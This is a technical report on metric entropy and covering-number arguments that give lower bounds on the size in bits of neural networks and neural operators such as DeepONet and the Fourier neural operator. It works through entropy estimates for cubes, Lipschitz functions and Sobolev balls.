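# Metric entropy lower bounds on the size of neural networks and neural operators

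## Background: learned maps between function spaces and what a size bound claims

A metric entropy lower bound is a proof by counting that no model below a certain size can approximate every member of a given class of functions, or of maps between functions, to a given accuracy. A model that fits into B bits of memory can take at most 2^B different forms. Suppose a class has more than 2^B members, any two of which differ by more than twice the tolerated error. Then at least two members would have to share a form, but no form can approximate both within that error. Mathematicians do this counting with covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover a set.

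The argument has become important for models that replace numerical solvers of differential equations. Li, Kovachki and colleagues reported in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020) that, on a two-dimensional flow problem with a 256 × 256 grid, a trained network took 0.005 seconds per solution and a conventional solver took 2.2 seconds. Such a replacement is attractive only if its size stays manageable as users ask for more accuracy.

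### Operators from differential equations

An operator is a map that takes a function as input and returns a function or, in the simplest case, a number. The viscous Burgers equation, a one-dimensional model of fluid flow, supplies a standard example:

$$\partial_t u + \partial_x\!\left(\tfrac{u^2}{2}\right) = \nu\,\partial_{xx}u, \qquad x\in(0,1),\quad t\in(0,1],$$

with viscosity ν and periodic boundary conditions. Each initial profile u₀ leads to one solution at time 1, and the operator of interest is the map G: u₀ ↦ u(·, 1). A conventional solver steps through time afresh for every new u₀. A learned model approximates G itself, so that a new profile costs one evaluation.

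A coefficient in the equation can play the part of the initial condition. In Darcy flow, −∇·(a∇u) = f on a square with u = 0 on the boundary, a(x) describes how easily a porous medium lets fluid through, u is the pressure, and the operator sends a to u. The equation is linear in u but the operator is not linear in a: doubling a halves u. Schwab, Westermann and Zech (2026), in *Operator Surrogates*, require a lower bound a ≥ a₋ > 0, which guarantees a unique solution and makes the operator Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. The constant comes out in a few lines. Subtract the equations for two coefficients, multiply by the difference of the solutions and integrate by parts:

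$$\|\nabla(u_1-u_2)\|_{L^2} \le \frac{\|f\|_{H^{-1}}}{a_-^2}\,\|a_1-a_2\|_{L^\infty}.$$

The left side measures gradients, and the right side measures the largest pointwise difference. Whether an operator is Lipschitz depends on the choice of these norms.

### How a neural operator turns functions into functions

A neural network maps vectors to vectors by alternating affine maps z ↦ Az + b with a scalar function, the activation, applied to each entry. A common choice of activation is the ReLU, max(z, 0). Training adjusts the matrices A (the weights) and the vectors b (the biases). A neural operator is a trainable operator built from such networks. *Operator Learning* (Kovachki, Lanthaler and Stuart, 2024) sorts the existing designs into two families.

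In one family an encoder turns the input function into m numbers, a network maps these to q numbers, and a decoder turns the q numbers into an output function. The DeepONet typically encodes u by its values at m fixed sensor points and returns

$$\Phi(u)(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{q} \beta_k\big(u(x_1),\dots,u(x_m)\big)\,\tau_k(y),$$

where training fits both the "branch" network β and the "trunk" network τ. PCA-Net instead uses principal component analysis, which extracts from the data the directions along which functions vary most: its encoder projects onto the m leading directions of the inputs, and its decoder combines the q leading directions of the outputs. The numbers m and q are the latent dimensions. In both designs every output lies in one fixed q-dimensional linear space, whatever the input. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Uniform Approximation for Operator Learning on Compact Sets*, split the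 error of such a model into a loss at the encoder, a loss at the decoder and the error of the network between them. If encoding shifts an input by δ and the target has Lipschitz constant L, the output moves by at most Lδ, up to a factor for the stability of the decoding step.

The Fourier neural operator (FNO) keeps functions as functions from layer to layer. A pointwise map first lifts u to a function v with several components, or channels, at each point. Each hidden layer then computes

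$$v(x) \;\mapsto\; \sigma\big(Wv(x) + b + (\mathcal{K}v)(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{K}v = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(R\cdot\mathcal{F}v).$$

The operator 𝒦 takes the Fourier transform of v, multiplies the coefficient at each frequency up to a cut-off by a trainable matrix R, drops the higher frequencies and transforms back. The matrix W acts point by point, and a last pointwise map produces the output. For Burgers' equation, Li and colleagues kept 16 frequencies and 64 channels, giving 16 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 complex weights in the Fourier part of each layer. That count does not depend on the grid used to sample u, so the same trained model runs at any resolution. Because the activation σ creates frequencies above the cut-off, the outputs of an FNO do not all lie in a fixed linear space.

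### Compact input sets and the Sobolev ball

Let L² be the space of square-integrable functions with norm ‖u‖ = (∫u²)^{1/2}, and let the target operator be G(u) = ‖u‖ on the unit ball of L². G is Lipschitz with constant 1. Because L² is infinite-dimensional, any linear encoder into m numbers maps some function of norm 1 to zero. The model then gives the same output for that function and for the zero function. The correct outputs are 1 and 0, so the model's error is at least 1/2 on one of them, however large m and the network are.

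Theorists restrict the inputs to a compact set K, meaning a closed set that finitely many balls of radius ε can cover for every ε > 0. The unit ball of L² is not compact, because it contains the functions √2 sin(2πkx) for k = 1, 2, 3, …, which are all at distance √2 from one another.

The usual way to obtain a compact set is to demand smoothness. For a bounded domain D in d-dimensional space with a reasonable boundary, the Sobolev ball is

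$$K = \{u \in H^s(D) : \|u\|_{H^s} \le C\}, \qquad \|u\|_{H^s}^2 = \sum_{|\nu|\le s}\|D^\nu u\|_{L^2}^2 ,$$

where the sum runs over u itself and all its partial derivatives up to order s. Here d is the number of variables on which each function depends: 1 for a Burgers profile, 2 for a Darcy coefficient on a square. The number s is the count of derivatives under control. Distances between members of K remain L² distances.

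With d = 1, s = 1 and C = 10, the wave A sin(2πkx) belongs to the ball when A²(1 + 4π²k²)/2 ≤ 100. The amplitude A can therefore be at most 2.2 at k = 1, 0.23 at k = 10 and 0.023 at k = 100, so the ball contains fast oscillations only at small amplitudes. In general, dropping all frequencies above M from a member of K costs an L² error of order M^{−s} and leaves about M^d coefficients, so n coefficients give an error of order n^{−s/d}. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) lists the same rate for polynomials and finite elements. More derivatives shrink the set and more variables enlarge it, and the exponent depends on both through the ratio s/d.

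The choice of K affects the size bound. In finitely many dimensions, the best approximation rate is the same on any reasonable compact domain with an interior. In a function space, a compact set has no interior, because any function in it can be moved outside by adding a small but sufficiently rough ripple. Lanthaler and Stuart (2023) stress in *The Parametric Complexity of Operator Learning* that the rate then depends on the structure of the set. A size bound for the ball in H¹ therefore does not carry over unchanged to the ball in H².

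### Worst-case and average error

Write Φ(·; θ) for a neural operator with parameters θ. The worst-case error over a compact input set is

$$\sup_{u\in K}\|G(u)-\Phi(u;\theta)\|,$$

and the average error over an input distribution μ is

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mu}\,\|G(u)-\Phi(u;\theta)\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 2, the L^p(μ) error is the root mean squared error, which training minimises over a finite sample (Brugiapaglia, Franco and Nelsen, *A short tour of operator learning theory*, 2026). The inputs need not lie in a compact set, so μ can be a Gaussian distribution over functions, with no bound on the size of an input. Lanthaler, Mishra and Karniadakis adopted this error in *Error estimates for DeepONets* (2021) because they judged that requiring compactness excludes most examples of practical interest.

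Worst-case and average error can differ widely. A model that is off by 1 on one input in 10,000 and exact elsewhere has a worst-case error of 1 and a root mean squared error of 0.01. If μ is supported on K, the average error never exceeds the worst-case error. A lower bound on the average error is then the stronger result, because it also rules out models that fail only on rare inputs. Lanthaler (2024) proves bounds for both kinds of error in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators*.

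### Size in parameters and size in bits

A model's size in parameters is the number of adjustable real numbers it contains. Lanthaler and Stuart count only the non-zero weights and biases, so a large network with mostly zero entries counts as small. Size in bits is the number of binary digits needed to store those numbers. To make it finite, we quantise the parameters θ, restricting them to a finite set Θ of values. If Θ has at most 2^B members, B bits can identify any one of them, and N parameters of τ bits each need B = Nτ. A two-dimensional FNO that Li and colleagues trained on the Navier–Stokes equations has 414,517 parameters. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these take 13,264,544 bits, so this architecture can realise at most 2^{13,264,544} different operators, however long it is trained.

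Size bounds stated in bits hold for every architecture and activation, but bounds stated in real parameters do not, because one real number can have unlimited digits. Schwab and colleagues note that most published approximation rates nevertheless assume exact real weights.

A small latent dimension does not guarantee a small network. Liu and Shen give a compact set on which a number of coordinates algebraic in 1/δ is enough to reconstruct every input to accuracy δ. However, there is a smooth operator on the same set that a ReLU network reading linear measurements of the input can approximate only with exponentially many non-zero weights.

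### The order of the quantifiers

Fix a class 𝒜 of target operators, for instance all operators on K that return a number of size at most 1 and have Lipschitz constant at most 1. Number-valued operators are enough for a lower bound, since each of them is also an operator that returns a constant function. The minimax error of a quantised architecture on 𝒜 is the error on the hardest member when each member gets its own best parameters:

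$$\sup_{G\in\mathcal{A}}\;\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\|G-\Phi(\cdot\,;\theta)\|.$$

The norm here stands for either of the two errors above. A lower bound B(ε) on size in bits means that for every architecture Φ and every parameter set Θ that fits into fewer than B(ε) bits, there is a target G in 𝒜 for which every θ in Θ gives an error greater than ε.

The bound fixes the architecture first, then the target, and then allows the parameters to be chosen with full knowledge of the target. Better optimisation or more data therefore cannot get around it, because it already allows the best possible parameters. The bound does not identify the hard target, which may differ between architectures. Choosing the target before the architecture would give a much stronger claim, that one particular operator is hard for every small architecture. That claim is false when size is measured in bits, because any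 single operator can be built into the architecture, which then needs no parameters. A particular operator can also need far fewer parameters than its class does. General Lipschitz operators require exponential size, but *Quantitative Sobolev Approximation Bounds for Neural Operators* (2026) derives a polynomial parameter count for the Burgers map, which is Lipschitz in the L² norm on a ball in H¹.

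Universal approximation theorems put the quantifiers in a different order, choosing the model's size last and placing no limit on it. Cybenko and Hornik proved them for functions around 1990, and Chen and Chen extended them to operators in 1995. In the version that Kovachki and colleagues present, for every continuous operator G, compact set K and ε > 0, there exist latent dimensions, an encoder, a decoder and a continuous map between the latent spaces that together approximate G on K with worst-case error at most ε. *New universal operator approximation theorem for encoder-decoder architectures* (2025) strengthens the result to a single sequence of models that converges uniformly on every compact set, but the point in the sequence at which the error drops below ε still depends on the set. Lanthaler and colleagues observe that universality does not determine how many sensors or weights a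 DeepONet needs. These theorems are compatible with a lower bound because every operator in a class can have an accurate model of some size even if no single architecture of B bits can approximate them all accurately.

### Algebraic and exponential growth

The required size grows algebraically if it scales like a power ε^{−k} of the inverse accuracy, and exponentially if it scales like exp(cε^{−γ}) with c, γ > 0. The table sets all constants to 1.

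| Accuracy ε | ε^{−3} | ε^{−10} | exp(ε^{−1/2}) | exp(ε^{−1}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 24 | 22,026 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 88 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 0.02 | 125,000 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1,177 | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| 0.01 | 10⁶ | 10²⁰ | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

Halving ε multiplies ε^{−3} by eight but squares exp(1/ε). Lanthaler and Stuart use this difference between algebraic and exponential growth to define success in operator learning: a method beats the "curse of parametric complexity" on a problem if its size grows only algebraically in 1/ε. The distinction describes the limit of small ε, and the table shows that an exponential can remain smaller than an algebraic function until ε is quite small. At ε = 0.1, the algebraic ε^{−10} is far larger than either exponential, and exp(ε^{−1/2}) stays below ε^{−3} until ε falls to about 0.0035. An exponential bound with a small γ, or with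 an unknown constant c, may therefore place no useful limit on size at the one per cent accuracy that many applications need.

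## Covering numbers, packing numbers and code length

To make the counting argument quantitative, we must count the elements that remain distinguishable at a given accuracy. Let K be a compact set in a normed space V. The elements of K can be vectors, functions or operators, because the definitions use only the distance ‖f − g‖ between them.

The covering number N(K; ε) is the smallest number of closed balls of radius ε, with centres anywhere in V, that cover K. The metric entropy is H(K; ε) = log₂ N(K; ε). Despite its name, it involves no probabilities, so a function that almost never occurs in practice counts as much as a common one. The packing number M(K; ε) is the largest number of points in K whose pairwise distances are all at least ε.

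Kolmogorov introduced metric entropy in the 1950s. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959), in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*, gave a systematic account of it, collecting results that they, Babenko, Vitushkin and Yerokhin had published since 1954. Their "ε-capacity" is the logarithm of the packing number. Mao and Xu name Uspenskii as a co-originator of metric entropy, but Clements (1963), in *Entropies of Several Sets of Real Valued Functions*, credits Kolmogorov alone.

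The centres of the balls may lie outside K, which can make a cover smaller. If K consists of the two numbers 0 and 1, a single ball of radius 1/2 around 1/2 covers it, but a ball of the same radius around 0 does not contain 1. For this reason, *Lipschitz widths* (2021) defines a separate "inner" covering number, with all centres in K. Moving each centre to a point of K inside its ball at most doubles the radius needed, so the choice affects constants but not growth rates. Allowing centres outside K is useful for neural operators, because a network that approximates a 1-Lipschitz operator need not be 1-Lipschitz.

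### Bounding one count by the other

An explicit cover bounds N(K; ε) from above. A lower bound is harder to prove directly, because it concerns every possible cover. A packing supplies one through the inequalities that Lanthaler uses:

$$M(K;3\varepsilon)\;\le\;N(K;\varepsilon)\;\le\;M(K;\varepsilon).$$

For the right-hand inequality, take a largest possible packing f₁, …, f_M of K, with points at pairwise distance at least ε. Every f in K lies at distance less than ε from some f_j, because otherwise we could add f to the packing. The M balls of radius ε around these points therefore cover K.

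For the left-hand inequality, take any points of K at pairwise distance at least 3ε and any cover by closed balls of radius ε. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ε apart, so each ball contains at most one of the chosen points. The cover therefore has at least as many balls as there are chosen points.

Under these definitions, the 3 cannot be replaced by 2. If K consists of the numbers 0 and 2ε, one closed ball of radius ε around ε covers it, yet M(K; 2ε) = 2. Lanthaler remarks that any factor above 2 would work. Clements and *Metric entropy of causal, discrete-time LTI systems* (2022) can use exactly 2 because they require the distances in a packing to be strictly greater than the threshold. If N(K; ε) or H(K; ε) grows like a power ε^{−k}, the choice of convention changes only the constant in front.

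### The coding theorem

A code of B bits for K consists of an encoder E, which assigns a string of B bits to each f in K, and a decoder D, which assigns an element of V to each string. The code reproduces K to accuracy ε if ‖f − D(E(f))‖ ≤ ε for every f in K. Such a code exists exactly when B ≥ H(K; ε), so the shortest has ⌈H(K; ε)⌉ bits.

Suppose first that a code of B bits reproduces K to accuracy ε. There are 2^B strings of B bits, so the decoder has at most 2^B different outputs. Every f in K lies within ε of one of these outputs, so the closed balls of radius ε around them cover K. Hence N(K; ε) ≤ 2^B, and taking logarithms gives B ≥ H(K; ε).

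Now suppose that B ≥ H(K; ε), and cover K by N(K; ε) balls. Since N(K; ε) ≤ 2^B, each centre can have its own string of B bits. The encoder maps f to the string of some centre within ε of f, and the decoder returns that centre. Lanthaler's lower bounds on model size need only the first half of this proof, and *Metric entropy of Kähler potentials* (2026) gives both halves. Allowing strings of unequal length would shorten the longest string by at most one bit, because only 2^{B+1} − 1 strings have at most B bits.

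The theorem puts no condition on the encoder or the decoder. The encoder can use the exact values of f at every point and search the whole list of centres, however long that takes. The list can be built into the decoder, and its size does not count towards B. Neither map has to be continuous. *Chronological stability for nonstationary matrix refinement* (2026) applies the theorem to the storage of multiscale profiles and states that the decoder and the requested accuracy are shared information, and that only the bits that single out one target count.

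The decoder is unrestricted, so a short code may not be practical. A set with an entropy of 99 bits has a 99-bit code, but a decoder that uses a stored list would need up to 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29) entries. The existence of the code does not establish whether a network described by a comparable number of bits could compute the entries instead.

Running the theorem in the other direction, from bits to accuracy, leads to the entropy number

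$$\varepsilon_m(K)=\inf\{\varepsilon>0 : N(K;\varepsilon)\le 2^m\}.$$

An m-bit code can reach any accuracy coarser than ε_m(K) but none finer. Mao and Xu state this as an exact equality between ε_m(K) and the smallest worst-case error over all decoders with m-bit inputs. They call ε_m the "metric entropy", a term that always means H in this report. Liu and Shen allow 2^{m−1} balls instead of 2^m, which shifts the index by one and does not affect rates.

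### Ten numbers between 0 and 1

Let K be the cube [0,1]^10, let the distance between two points be the largest difference in any coordinate, and let ε = 0.05. A ball of radius ε is a cube with sides of length 0.1. Ten intervals of length 0.1 cover [0,1], so 10^10 of these cubes cover K.

Covering K takes at least 10^10 balls of radius 0.05. The 10^10 points whose coordinates all belong to {0, 1/9, 2/9, …, 1} are at least 1/9 apart, and two points in one ball are at most 0.1 apart, so no ball contains two of them. Therefore N(K; 0.05) = 10^10 and H(K; 0.05) = 10 log₂ 10 ≈ 33.2, so the shortest code with accuracy 0.05 has 34 bits. With 33 bits, the best possible accuracy is 1/18, or about 0.056.

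Encoding the ten coordinates separately takes 40 bits. Each coordinate has ten intervals and three bits can distinguish only eight, so each needs four bits. Numbering all 10^10 small cubes together takes 34 bits.

The general inequalities are loose for the same cube. Its packing numbers are M(K; 0.15) = 7^10 and M(K; 0.05) = 21^10, so in bits the chain is 28.1 ≤ 33.2 ≤ 43.9. A packing at distance 3ε therefore gives a valid lower bound, about five bits below the metric entropy.

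For general ε and dimension d, the count is ⌈1/(2ε)⌉^d, so the entropy is close to d log₂(1/(2ε)). The entropy grows at the same rate in other norms. Lanthaler derives a lower bound by comparing volumes. A ball of radius ε in d dimensions has volume C_d ε^d, so covering a set of volume v takes at least v/(C_d ε^d) balls. The entropy is therefore at least d log₂(1/ε) minus a constant, and a grid gives a matching upper bound for any bounded set.

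The dimension determines how fast the entropy grows as ε → 0, but not its value at a particular ε. Mao and Xu point out that, at a fixed ε, a long enough interval has higher entropy than a cube of any given dimension. An interval of length 10^9 needs 10^10 balls of radius 0.05, the same number as the ten-dimensional cube.

### Functions with slope at most 1

Now let K be the set of functions f on [0,1] with f(0) = 0 and |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|, and let distance be the largest pointwise difference. Clements quotes Kolmogorov's result that the entropy of Lipschitz functions on an interval is of order 1/ε. For this particular class, a direct count gives the exact value. With n = ⌈1/ε⌉ and ε < 1,

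$$H(K;\varepsilon) = n-1 .$$

To build a cover, cut [0,1] into n cells of length ε, the last of which may be shorter. Take all continuous functions that are zero on the first cell and have slope 1 or −1 on each later cell. There are 2^{n−1} of them. Every f in K lies within ε of one of them, which we can find by the following rule.

- On the first cell, |f(x) − g(x)| = |f(x)| ≤ x ≤ ε, whatever f is.
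- On a later cell from a to b, let g rise if f(b) ≥ g(a), and let it fall otherwise.

Suppose that |f − g| ≤ ε at a and that g rises with slope 1 on the cell [a, b]. Since f has slope at most 1, f − g cannot increase across the cell. It is at most ε at a, and at b it equals f(b) − g(a) − (b − a), which is at least −ε. So |f − g| ≤ ε on the whole cell. The case where g falls is symmetric, and the same argument applies to the next cell.

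For the lower bound, we divide [0,1] into n − 1 equal cells of length δ = 1/(n − 1) > ε and consider the 2^{n−1} continuous functions that start at 0 and have slope 1 or −1 on each cell. Any two of these functions agree until the first cell where their slopes differ, and at the right end of that cell they differ by 2δ > 2ε. No closed ball of radius ε contains both, so every cover by such balls has at least 2^{n−1} of them.

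At ε = 0.05 the entropy is 19 bits, one for the direction on each cell after the first. If the functions may start anywhere and need only satisfy |f| ≤ 1, the code must also record a starting value. Choosing one of n starting values and a direction on each of the n cells takes n + log₂ n bits, or 24.3 at ε = 0.05. The entropy is still 1/ε to leading order.

### Logarithmic and power growth

The shortest codes for the two examples have these lengths in bits:

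| Accuracy ε | Ten numbers in [0,1] | 1-Lipschitz function with f(0) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34 | 19 |
| 0.005 | 67 | 199 |
| 0.0005 | 100 | 1,999 |
| 0.00005 | 133 | 19,999 |

Each further decimal place of accuracy adds about 33 bits for the cube, because each of the ten coordinates needs one more digit. For the functions it multiplies the number of bits by ten, because it requires ten times as many cells, each with its own direction. With m bits, the error given by the entropy numbers falls roughly like 2^{−m/10} for the cube and is exactly 1/(m + 1) for the functions.

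A space with infinitely many coordinates can have entropy that grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε. *Quantitative Coding and Complexity Theory of Continuous Data* (2020) considers the Hilbert cube, the set of all infinite sequences of numbers in [0,1], with a metric that makes it compact. Its entropy at accuracy ε = 2^{−n} is of order n², or (log 1/ε)². This is expected if the j-th coordinate has weight 2^{−j}, since it then needs only about n − j bits and the coordinates beyond the n-th need none. Entropy grows like a power of 1/ε when the number of coordinates that matter also grows like a power of 1/ε, as the number of cells does for Lipschitz functions.

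Kolmogorov's general result, as Clements restates it, covers functions of n variables on the unit cube whose partial derivatives up to order p are bounded and whose partial derivatives of order p satisfy a Hölder condition of exponent α. With q = p + α, the entropy of this class in the maximum norm is of order (1/ε)^{n/q}. As with the approximation rate for Sobolev balls, the exponent n/q depends on the number of variables and the smoothness. Clements proved that the order stays the same when the distance is the average of |f − g| instead of its maximum.

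The first striking use of these exponents was a proof that compositions of a certain kind cannot represent every function. The question goes back to Hilbert's thirteenth problem: can functions of fewer variables generate all functions of n variables? Kolmogorov and Vitushkin showed that they cannot if every function involved must have the same degree of smoothness. A simple case shows the idea. Suppose that every function of three variables with smoothness q ≥ 1 had the form

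$$f(x,y,z)=g\big(a(x,y),\,b(y,z)\big),$$

where g, a and b also have smoothness q and obey fixed bounds on their derivatives. To code f, it would be enough to code g, a and b to accuracy ε, at a cost of order ε^{−2/q} bits. Because g is Lipschitz, the resulting error in f would be at most a constant times ε. The whole class would then have entropy of order at most ε^{−2/q}, but its entropy is of order ε^{−3/q}, which is larger once ε is small. Some smooth function of three variables therefore has no such representation.

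The smoothness condition on g, a and b is essential. Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that sums and compositions of continuous functions of one variable can represent every continuous function of several variables. The counting argument does not contradict this result. Bounds on size alone do not make a set of continuous functions compact, so without smoothness the code for g, a and b has no finite length.

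## The entropy of a Sobolev ball

The Lipschitz functions of the previous section need about 1/ε bits. The corresponding count for Sobolev balls is due to Birman and Solomyak (1967), in *Piecewise-polynomial approximations of functions of the classes $W_p^\alpha$*. Let K be the unit ball of H^s on a bounded d-dimensional domain with a Lipschitz boundary. In the L² distance there are constants c₁, c₂ > 0 such that, for all small ε,

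$$c_1\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}\;\le\;H(K;\varepsilon)\;\le\;c_2\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}.$$

The constants depend on s and the domain, but not on ε. Mao and Xu write the same theorem in terms of entropy numbers. With m bits, the best possible error is of order m^{−s/d}. Lorentz's 1966 survey *Metric entropy and approximation* lists a 1960 paper by Smolyak on the L² entropy of smoothness classes.

Approximating a member of K with n frequency coefficients gives an error of order n^{−s/d}, so reaching accuracy ε takes about ε^{−d/s} coefficients. By the theorem, a constant number of bits per coefficient is enough on average. No code can reduce the total number of bits by more than a constant factor, whether or not it uses frequencies.

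Dividing every function by C shows that a ball of radius C has entropy of order (C/ε)^{d/s}. *Fractional is Better* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2026) uses this estimate to derive approximation rates for neural operators. Multiplying the radius by ten multiplies the number of bits by 10 when d/s = 1 and by 10^10 when d/s = 10.

### The lower bound: a signed bump in every cell

For the lower bound we need many functions in K that lie far apart. Assume that the domain is the unit cube and that s is a whole number. Any other domain contains a small cube, and working inside it changes only the constant. Fix a smooth function φ that is not identically zero but vanishes outside the cube and near its boundary.

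Cut the cube into n^d cells of side 1/n and number the cells by vectors j with entries from 0 to n − 1. The function φ(nx − j) is a copy of φ shrunk to fit cell j. For each choice of signs σ_j = ±1, let

$$f_\sigma(x)=a\,n^{-s}\sum_{j}\sigma_j\,\varphi(nx-j),\qquad a=\frac{1}{\|\varphi\|_{H^s}}.$$

We first check that f_σ belongs to K. Each derivative of φ(nx − j) brings out a factor n. The bumps do not overlap, so their squared norms add up, and the n^d cells have volume n^{−d} each. Hence

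$$\|D^\nu f_\sigma\|_{L^2}^2=a^2\,n^{2(|\nu|-s)}\,\|D^\nu\varphi\|_{L^2}^2\;\le\;a^2\,\|D^\nu\varphi\|_{L^2}^2\qquad(|\nu|\le s).$$

Summing over all ν with |ν| ≤ s gives ‖f_σ‖_{H^s} ≤ 1. Bumps of height much larger than n^{−s} would violate the bound on the derivatives of order s.

If two sign patterns σ and τ differ in k cells, the same calculation gives

$$\|f_\sigma-f_\tau\|_{L^2}=2a\,\|\varphi\|_{L^2}\,n^{-s}\Big(\frac{k}{n^d}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

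There are 2^{n^d} patterns, but some pairs differ in a single cell and are about n^{−s−d/2} apart. If we kept them all, ε would have to be that small, and the lower bound would be of order ε^{−2d/(2s+d)}, which is too weak. We therefore keep a subset in which any two patterns differ in at least a quarter of the cells.

The Gilbert–Varshamov bound from coding theory, as *Optimal functional supervised classification with separation condition* (2018) quotes it, guarantees at least e^{n^d/8} patterns, any two of which differ in more than n^d/4 cells. The proof resembles the one that bounds a covering number by a packing number. If a family of such patterns is as large as possible, every pattern differs from some member in at most n^d/4 cells, since otherwise we could add it. The fraction of all patterns this close to a given member is the probability that n^d fair coin tosses give at most n^d/4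 heads. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this probability by e^{−n^d/8}, so the family must have at least e^{n^d/8} members, which is more than 2^{n^d/8}.

With 10 × 10 cells, for example, the bound guarantees about 268,000 of the 2^100 patterns, or about 18 bits out of 100. Because we lose only a constant fraction of the bits, the exponent of the final bound does not change.

The functions we have kept are at least a‖φ‖n^{−s} apart, where ‖φ‖ is the L² norm. Set 3ε equal to this distance. The inequality M(K; 3ε) ≤ N(K; ε) then gives

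$$H(K;\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\frac{n^d}{8}=\frac18\Big(\frac{a\,\|\varphi\|_{L^2}}{3\,\varepsilon}\Big)^{d/s}.$$

For values of ε between those that whole numbers n produce, rounding n down costs at most a factor of 2^d.

The construction also works for classes not defined by a Sobolev norm. *Covering Numbers for Convex Functions* (2012) adds perturbations on a grid to a quadratic function, keeping them small enough that the sum stays convex, and selects patterns by the same lemma. The entropy of bounded convex functions in the L¹ distance is therefore at least of order ε^{−d/2}, the same exponent as for a Sobolev ball with s = 2.

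### The upper bound: more bits for coarse frequencies

For the upper bound we need a code that uses few bits. We first treat periodic functions on the unit cube. Up to constants, K consists of the functions whose Fourier coefficients a_k satisfy Σ(1 + |k|²)^s |a_k|² ≤ 1. We group the frequencies with 2^{ℓ−1} ≤ |k| < 2^ℓ into level ℓ. This level has about 2^{ℓd} coefficients, which form a vector of Euclidean norm at most about 2^{−ℓs}.

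Choose L so that 2^{−Ls} = ε. Dropping all levels beyond L then costs an error of order ε. For the remaining levels we use a standard covering estimate: in D dimensions, (3r/δ)^D balls of radius δ ≤ r are enough to cover a ball of radius r. On level L − j we take δ = 2^{−j}ε. The ratio r/δ is then 2^{(s+1)j}, so each coefficient on this level costs (s + 1)j + log₂ 3 bits. The errors of all levels add up to at most 2ε, and the total number of bits is at most a constant times

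$$\sum_{j\ge 0}2^{(L-j)d}\,\big[(s+1)j+2\big]\;\le\;C\,2^{Ld}=C\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}.$$

The finest level gets two bits per coefficient. As the levels get coarser, the number of bits per coefficient grows only linearly while the number of coefficients shrinks geometrically, so the sum converges. For a domain with a Lipschitz boundary, one first extends each function to a larger cube, which increases its norm by at most a constant factor.

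If all N = ε^{−d/s} coefficients instead receive the same number of bits, the total is of order N log N. Rounding errors of size δ in N coefficients add up to an L² error of √N·δ, so we need δ = ε/√N. A coefficient may be as large as 1, so it takes log₂(√N/ε) = (1/2 + s/d) log₂ N bits. With d = s = 1, this is 15 bits per coefficient for N = 1,024 and 30 bits for N = 1 million, while the allocation by levels uses four bits per coefficient on average in both cases.

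Mao and Xu quantise all polynomial coefficients with the same precision and obtain an error of order (B/log₂ B)^{−s/d} from B bits. They conclude that most classical methods are suboptimal when size is measured in bits. For smooth functions in L², however, the logarithm arises because every coefficient gets the same precision. The coefficients of high-degree polynomials are small, so allocating bits by level removes the logarithm.

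### The norm that measures the error

The same ball can have small, large or infinite entropy, depending on the norm that measures the error. Suppose that the error must be small in H^t for some t < s, so that t derivatives of the approximation have to be accurate too. Each derivative multiplies the difference of two bump functions by n. They are then n^{−(s−t)} apart instead of n^{−s}, and the entropy becomes

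$$H(K;\varepsilon)\;\asymp\;\varepsilon^{-d/(s-t)},$$

where ≍ means equality up to constant factors.

For functions of two variables in the unit ball of H², the entropy is of order ε^{−1} when the error is measured in L² and ε^{−2} when it is measured in H¹. At ε = 0.01, with constants set to one, these are 100 and 10,000 bits. *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Encodable Weights in Smoothness Spaces* (Gühring and Raslan, 2020) gives the exponent d/(s − t) for Sobolev spaces built on any L^p with 1 ≤ p ≤ ∞, and derives from it how many weights a network needs. The paper is motivated by differential equations. For example, weak solutions of the fourth-order biharmonic equation lie in a subspace of H², so a useful approximation must have accurate second derivatives.

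As t approaches s, the exponent tends to infinity. At t = s, finitely many balls of small enough radius cannot cover the Sobolev ball, because it is not compact in its own norm. In one dimension, sine waves divided by their H^s norms show this, just as sine waves do for the unit ball of L². In general, an embedding is compact exactly when its entropy numbers tend to zero, as *Nuclear and compact embeddings in function spaces of generalised smoothness* (2022) notes.

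### When a Sobolev ball is compact in L^q

Let W^{s,p} be the space of functions whose derivatives up to order s have finite L^p norm, so that W^{s,2} = H^s, and let L^q measure the error. A single bump shows when the unit ball is compact. If a bump has width 1/n and height h, its derivatives of order s have L^p norm about h·n^{s−d/p}. The ball therefore allows heights up to about n^{d/p−s}, and the L^q norm of the bump is then about

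$$n^{\,d(1/p-1/q)-s}.$$

This tends to zero for narrow bumps exactly when

$$\frac1p-\frac1q<\frac sd .$$

Under this condition, W^{s,p} embeds compactly in L^q on a bounded domain with a Lipschitz boundary. *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) assumes it for both Sobolev and Besov spaces. For H¹ functions of three variables, the condition is q < 6.

If the two sides are equal, the ball contains bumps of widths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on with about the same L^q norm. Bumps that don't overlap are at least a fixed distance apart in L^q, so the covering number is infinite for small ε. The space may still embed in L^q, as H¹ does in L⁶ in three dimensions. *Strict s-numbers of non-compact Sobolev embeddings into continuous functions* (2017) examines such cases, including functions on an interval with an integrable derivative. For these functions, the Kolmogorov width,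 the smallest worst-case error of any n-dimensional linear space, stays above a positive constant for all n.

If s/d > 1/p − 1/q, the entropy exponent is d/s regardless of p and q. This is less obvious when q > p, because a function in the ball can be concentrated in a few cells, and keeping its lowest N frequencies then gives an error that decays only like N^{−(s/d−1/p+1/q)}. A code can do better by recording which cells the function is large in and using its bits there.

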